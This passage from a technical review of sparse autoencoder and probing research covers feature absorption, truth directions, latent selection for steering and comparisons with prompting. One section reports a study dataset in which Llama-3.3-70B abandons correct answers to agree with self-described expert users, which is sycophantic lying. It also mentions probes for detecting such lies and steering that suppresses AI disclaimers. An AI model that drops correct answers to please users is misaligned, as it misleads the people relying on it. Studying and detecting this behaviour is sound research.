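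They tested this with Matryoshka SAEs at an L0 of 20. Masking raised the absorption score, where higher means less absorption, from 86.1 to 88.5 on Pythia-160M and from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma 2 2B. On the eight shifted tasks of Kantamneni and colleagues, average AUC rose by about 1.5% on Pythia and 2.4% on Gemma, but probes on raw activations remained better. These results are consistent with gaps causing some of the failures, though masking could help transfer in other ways. The benefit also depends on sparsity, since masking slightly increased absorption on Gemma at an L0 of 80 or 160.

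Some failures in new contexts come from the encoder, even when the decoder directions are right. *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, a 2026 paper on new combinations of familiar concepts, uses a toy model with three features, two of which are active at a time. Training includes the first with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. Even SAEs trained with the true feature strengths as labels failed on the missing pair.

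A plane shows how this can happen. Suppose features A, B and C have directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An encoder row of (1, 0.58) measures the strength of A correctly whenever A occurs with B, and gives zero or less when B and C occur without A. It therefore makes no mistake on the training pairs. But if A and C occur together with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, −0.87), and the encoder computes

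$$1 \times 0.5 + 0.58 \times (-0.87) \approx 0$$

The latent for A does not fire although A is fully present. Sparse coding avoids this error by dropping the encoder and finding, for each input, the few strengths that best reconstruct it from the decoder directions. Here the only solution with at most two active latents is A and C at strength 1. Sparse coding also recovered all three features in the paper's toy model. The search takes more computation than a single encoder pass. It also changes when latents fire, so a researcher who adopted it for an existing dictionary would have to recheck the old descriptions.

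## Which latents work for interventions

An encoder that misses cases is less of a problem for steering than for detection, because steering adds a latent's decoder direction whether or not the latent fires. Ablation does depend on the encoder: if the latent for "starts with S" does not fire on "short", there is no contribution to subtract. A latent that misses cases can therefore work well for adding a concept even if it works poorly for removing it.

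Steering depends on the latent's direction. A direction that holds across many contexts might change behaviour in all of them, or it might not match any single context well enough to have much effect.

### General and specific directions for truth

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of general and specific directions, using truth as the concept. Its directions come from linear probes, not a dictionary, so the results apply to latents only by analogy.

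They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They also built two sets of lies. For the first, sycophantic lying, they asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and proposed an answer. The model counts as lying if it drops its original answer to agree with the user. In the second set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects false statements and a true one counts as the lie.

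A probe trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but its AUC was only about 0.55 on both sets of lies, little better than guessing. A single probe trained on all the data together did well on all of it, so a general direction exists, but training on one kind of truth doesn't find it.

Ordinary cosine similarity between two probes was a mediocre guide to whether one would work on the other's data ($R^2 = 0.56$). Ying and colleagues got an almost perfect prediction ($R^2 = 0.98$) by weighting each direction by how much the test activations vary along it. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of those activations, the weighted similarity of probes $w_A$ and $w_B$ is

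$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0, but their weighted cosine is $(100-1)/(100+1) \approx 0.98$, because both probes' outputs depend almost entirely on the first number. The probes would classify inputs nearly alike but might steer differently, since adding (1, 1) raises the second number and adding (1, −1) lowers it. A direction can therefore detect a property very well and still have unexpected effects when added to the activations.

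Ying and colleagues developed a procedure called Stratified INLP to separate general from specific directions. They train a probe on all the sets together, remove its direction from every activation, train another probe on what is left, and repeat. This produces several perpendicular directions that work across all the sets. They then remove those directions, along with others that only some sets share, and repeat the procedure on one set at a time. The resulting directions were accurate on their own set and close to chance on the rest.

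The steering test used Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions, each paired with its correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The score was the correct answer's log-probability minus the wrong answer's. Steering with the specific directions raised it by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the correct answer was three times as probable as the wrong one before steering, these changes would make it about 3.15 and 2.80 times as probable. On the questions where the model was most confident before steering, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11. The useful directions worked by making the wrong answer less probable, but they did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones.

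This is weak evidence that specific directions steer better in general. The questions tested factual knowledge, which closely matches many of the datasets behind the specific directions, whereas the general direction also had to fit sycophantic lying. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more damage than the general one. The specific directions that worked better may have done so only because they matched the task, and a fairer test would also steer the model on sycophantic prompts. Alternatively, Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a mixture of specific ones which a probe can read but the model does not use. It would then be useful for monitoring but not for steering.

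How well a truth direction generalizes also depends on where and how researchers look for it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes in Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, these probes classified negated statements almost perfectly backwards, so they had learned something closer to the presence of "not" than to truth. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

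Probes still transferred poorly to harder statements in every layer. A probe trained on counting two cities in a country had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The prompt also mattered. When Poulis and colleagues asked the model whether a simple factual statement was correct, the probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the one from the bare statement. A low ordinary cosine is weak evidence of a different direction by itself, for the reason Ying and colleagues give, but accuracy also dropped sharply in some layers. Poulis and colleagues did not test steering, but their results mean that a direction that fails to steer at one layer, as in the test by Ying and colleagues at layer 15, may still steer at another.

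### Detecting a concept and producing it

Dictionary latents show the same gap between detection and control. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure it with two scores. To estimate what each latent would make the model write, they multiply its decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into next-token logits, and list the 20 tokens with the highest logits.

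The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the latent most strongly that are also on this list. For the output score, Arad and colleagues steer the model strongly with the latent after the neutral words "In my experience," and find the listed token that ranks highest. If that token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, they compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

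with and without steering. The output score is the difference. For a token near the top of the ranking, the bracket is almost 1, so the score is roughly the probability that the token gains.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 fires on the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is almost zero. Steering with it after "She saw a" had no clear effect at moderate strengths, and at high strength the model repeated "school". The latent represents the word the model has just read, so adding it makes the model continue as if that word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

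Few latents have both high input scores and high output scores. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input scores were high in the first half of each model, output scores were high in the last third, and both were low in between. The latents that scored high on both tended to produce associated words instead of the concept, such as "lenses" for a latent whose top token was "contact".

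Discarding latents with low output scores improved steering. At the strictest threshold, the average number of listed tokens in a short continuation rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Discarding the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. The test is somewhat circular, because the same 20 tokens define both the output score and success.

Neither score measures how general a latent is. Output scores depend strongly on depth, so comparing a general latent from an early layer with a specific one from a late layer would mostly measure the difference between the layers.

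### Labels from the strongest activations

Researchers usually choose a latent for steering by its label, which comes from the passages where it fires most strongly. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) shows that adding a latent's direction can reduce the behaviour its label describes. The paper studies a latent in Qwen3-1.7B labelled as the model's disclaimer that it is an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. Adding the latent's direction at a strength of 500, about a third of the length of a typical activation, replaced the disclaimer with a contemplative, philosophical voice. At a strength of 1,000, no disclaimers remained.

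At 500, only a minority of the answers were fully coherent. The evidence from Gemma 2 2B is cleaner, because suppressing a latent with a similar label replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we" and the text stayed coherent. A preregistered search through 50 latents in Qwen found no other coherent case, so such switches may be rare or hard to observe. They are still a reason to test a latent at several strengths.

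Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that common checks for broken text can miss damage. In some settings, word variety fell to a third of its normal level, but checks for repeated loops and unusual length found no broken answers. Steering results that rely on such checks may therefore look better than they are.

Researchers can also label latents by their effects, as Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did for Gemma-3-4B in *Many Are My Names*. They amplified and suppressed each latent on 12 prompts, generated 72 texts, and had a language model describe the most consistent change. This takes far more compute than an output score, which needs only one pass through the model, but it can reveal effects that no list of tokens would capture. For example, some latents in layer 9 made the model abandon a role it was playing and comment on the role as an AI assistant. Most of these worked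 even after the character had replied, but only if the steering covered at least part of a later user message. A latent's effect can therefore depend on which tokens a researcher steers, as well as how strongly.

The labels also fit the pattern that Arad and colleagues found across layers. Latents that introduced a particular subject, such as teaching or heavy machinery, made up 2% of the selected latents in layer 9 and 21% in layer 22.

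### Whether width changes the cost of steering

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found no sign that the narrower latents of a wide dictionary steer refusal more weakly, even though each covers only part of a feature. They measured the smallest steering strength at which a latent raises the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, this strength averaged 3.39 both for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents and for one of about 65,000. The share of latents that never raised refusal by that much was also similar, at 12% in the smaller dictionary and 11% in the larger.

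The match is less exact than it looks, because Khan and colleagues tried only a few strengths and most latents reached the threshold at 2, 3 or 5. They also selected the 100 latents in each dictionary that seemed most relevant to refusal and had a measurable effect on the output, so the comparison shows that a wider dictionary still contains latents that steer well, but it doesn't show whether its typical latent does.

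Crowding predicted the strength an intervention needed better than dictionary width did. Latents whose decoder directions had many close neighbours needed less strength. The correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.29 in the narrower dictionary, −0.44 in the wider one and −0.55 in a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. It was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B and absent in Qwen3-8B among the latents that reached the threshold. Crowding matters only relative to other latents in the same dictionary. Average crowding was much higher in the wider Gemma dictionary (0.32 against 0.19), yet the average required strength was the same.

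The likely reason is that steering one latent also pushes the activation towards its neighbours. If a neighbour has a cosine similarity of 0.4, steering with a strength of 5 adds 2 units in the neighbour's direction. This helps when the neighbours promote the same behaviour. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of the efficient latents pointed more than three times as strongly towards refusal as the neighbours of the inefficient ones.

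The same spillover could cause side effects, which Khan and colleagues did not measure. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured two kinds: the number of latents in a later layer that steering disturbs, and how consistently a latent changes the model's predictions from text to text. More crowded latents disturbed more downstream latents in GPT-2 (a correlation of 0.47) and had less consistent effects in Pythia-70M (−0.36). So the latents that are easiest to steer may also be the least precise, though nobody has measured ease of steering and side effects on the same latents.

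Lim and colleagues found that crowded latents were also the most likely to recur across seeds. If that also holds in these dictionaries, stable latents may be easy to steer but still have side effects.

Duan mainly aimed to predict side effects without steering, using properties such as crowding, firing patterns and the latent's direct effect on token scores. The predictions beat simple baselines in all four models tested, but the most useful property differed between models. To test the effect of width, Duan compared dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents for Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the layers, texts and steering strength the same.

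| Measure | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in rank correlation over firing frequency alone | 0.451 | 0.420 |
| Gain over activation strength alone | 0.386 | 0.266 |
| Collateral per unit of effect, predicted-clean latents | 0.209 | 0.248 |
| Collateral per unit of effect, predicted-messy latents | 0.281 | 0.293 |

Side effects therefore remained predictable in the wider dictionary, but using the predictions to choose latents helped less. The difference in collateral between groups was clear at 32K (p = 0.0001) and uncertain at 128K (p = 0.09). With only 25 latents in each group, this is weak evidence that the benefit shrinks with width. We also can't tell from the table whether a wider dictionary's latents are messier, because the dictionary in which Duan counted collateral was also wider.

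### Removing or adding a feature in pieces

When a feature has split, ablating one of its latents may change nothing for two reasons. The latents may fire on different inputs, as the base64 latents do, or they may fire together, with any one of them more than enough to produce the model's behavior.

Suppose a model continues in French whenever its activation has more than 1 unit of a "French" direction, and two latents each supply 1.5. Ablating either one leaves 1.5 units, so the model still writes French, but ablating both leaves none. Each latent seems to have no effect when tested separately, although together they determine the language.

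*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan et al., 2025) found a milder version of this pattern in Gemma 2 2B. In some layers, ablating the two most French-specific latents together raised the model's loss on French text by more than the sum of the increases from ablating each alone. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was roughly the sum of the separate effects. The two latents thus partly compensate for each other, but only on French text.

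Their form of ablation is also stronger than subtracting a latent's contribution. For a latent with decoder direction $\hat d$ of length one, it removes everything in the activation $x$ that lies along that direction:

$$x' = x - \hat d\,\hat d^\top x$$

Projecting out a latent's direction works even where the latent is inactive, so it could remove "starts with S" from "short" despite absorption. However, it also removes whatever other features contribute along that direction. Ordinary ablation avoids this problem but needs latents that rarely fail to activate when their feature is present, like those of the Matryoshka SAEs that did well in concept-removal tests.

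Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report a stronger joint effect. In Qwen, suppressing any one of three latents (for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder) left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength introduced placeholder text. The joint intervention moved the activations almost twice as far as each single one, so its size could explain part of the difference. Size alone is not enough, since random directions of matching size produced placeholders in only 6 of 2,400 texts, compared with 7 of 72 for the three latents. The latents are nearly perpendicular, and nothing indicates that they are pieces of one split feature.

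If the pieces share a behaviour, steering with several of them should also work better than steering with one. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) builds a selection method on this idea. Existing methods rank latents by how differently they fire on examples with and without the wanted behaviour, then steer with the top $k$. Liu and colleagues take fewer latents from the top and fill the remaining places with those latents' closest neighbours by cosine similarity. They then multiply each neighbour's strength by its similarity to the nearest top-ranked latent.

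The table gives success rates (%) for making text more positive (sentiment) and less toxic (detoxification). Activation difference is a form of difference-in-means steering, which uses no dictionary.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, sentiment | Llama 2 7B, detoxification | Gemma 2 2B, sentiment | Gemma 2 2B, detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.2 | 62.8 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Activation difference | 45.0 | 67.9 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
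| Probe direction | 47.6 | 71.4 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
| Latents ranked by average strength | 59.7 | 80.8 | 46.9 | 73.8 |
| The same, with neighbours | 62.7 | 85.3 | 47.5 | 73.8 |
| Latents ranked by mutual information | 65.6 | 76.6 | 44.4 | 71.3 |
| The same, with neighbours | 66.9 | 77.8 | 46.4 | 75.5 |

Adding neighbours helped in nearly every case, but most gains were small, and Liu and colleagues used a lenient significance threshold (p < 0.1). In a separate test on Gemma, replacing the neighbours with random latents from the same pool lowered detoxification from 70.2% to 67.0%, so similarity seems to matter. But in the main comparison, adding neighbours barely improved detoxification with the same ranking method.

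It is also doubtful that the neighbours are mostly split pieces. Some pairs fit that idea, such as the latents for profanity and anger (cosine 0.20), but others don't, such as the latents for punctuation that marks pauses and for medical test results (cosine 0.44). The method may work partly because it averages out the peculiarities of single latents.

### Latents for particular languages

Language is a useful second case because a latent for French is specific to one language but can fire on text about any topic.

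Deng and colleagues ranked latents by their average strength in one language minus their average strength in nine others. In most languages, one latent scored far higher than the rest. These latents also respond to context. A French or Korean noun activated the Spanish latent more, and its own language's latent less, when it followed Spanish text. Ablating the top two latents for a language raised the loss much more on that language than on others. However, in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second French latent was also one of the top two for Spanish.

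Deng and colleagues then used the latents to determine when to apply a steering vector, and report better control over the output language than with the vector alone. The latent only needs to detect the language, since the change is produced by the vector, which comes from average activations in two languages.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, steered with the latents themselves. They searched about two million latents, from dictionaries for all layers of Llama 3.2 1B, for ones that fire on more than 10% of the tokens and at least 98% of the examples in one of 15 languages. Each latent also had to fire less than half as often in every other language. Only 540 latents met these conditions, mostly in the middle and late layers.

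Andrylie and colleagues steered with all of a language's latents at once, across all layers, instead of choosing one. Suppressing them made the model worse at predicting that language and had little effect on most others. Amplifying them hardly affected predictions in the target language but could disrupt others. English was an exception, perhaps because the model and dictionaries were trained on so much English that its latents are narrower and fire too rarely to meet the conditions.

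When the model generated text without a prompt, amplification often switched the output language. In one example, the model wrote code with English keywords but put German inside the quotation marks. Stronger steering switched the language more often but also produced more incoherent text.

The selected latents are among the most frequently active in their language, and several act together for each language, so their success doesn't show that narrow latents steer best. A latent for one French phrase would be just as specific to French but would probably not make the model write in French. The language directions of Chen and colleagues transferred unevenly, so success in one model doesn't guarantee success in another.

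### Simpler ways to steer

A latent that works better than other latents may still be a poor way to control a model. AxBench (Wu et al., 2025) compares SAE steering with simpler methods on hundreds of concepts. A language model rates each output on how well it expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an output that fails on one of them scores close to zero.

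Arad and colleagues reran the SAE part of the benchmark on Gemma 2 9B with their filter. The other rows show the results Wu and colleagues reported. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights, LoReFT trains an edit to the activations, and ReFT-r1 learns a steering direction from examples of the concept.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
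| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe comes from comparing their filtered results with the scores that Wu and colleagues reported. When Arad and colleagues reran the method without a filter, it already scored much higher than those reported scores, perhaps because they sampled different instructions or because the language model rated differently. The strictest filter improved on the rerun's score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

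The filter may also make the task easier. AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, so rejecting a latent presumably removes its concept from the average, while the other methods are still scored on every concept. The result shows that output scores identify concepts the dictionary can steer well, but not that a user who wants a rejected concept could find a better latent for it.

Even with the filter, the best SAE result was only about half the score for prompting. Shafran and colleagues also found that prompting beat both SAEs and regional methods. Liu and colleagues report better results for dictionaries. In both models, steering with many latents beat the activation difference on sentiment and detoxification. But on a third task, which tests whether the model follows a text that contradicts what it learned in training, the activation difference scored 60.3% on Gemma, slightly above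 the 60.1% for the best selection of latents. Their comparison did not include prompting.
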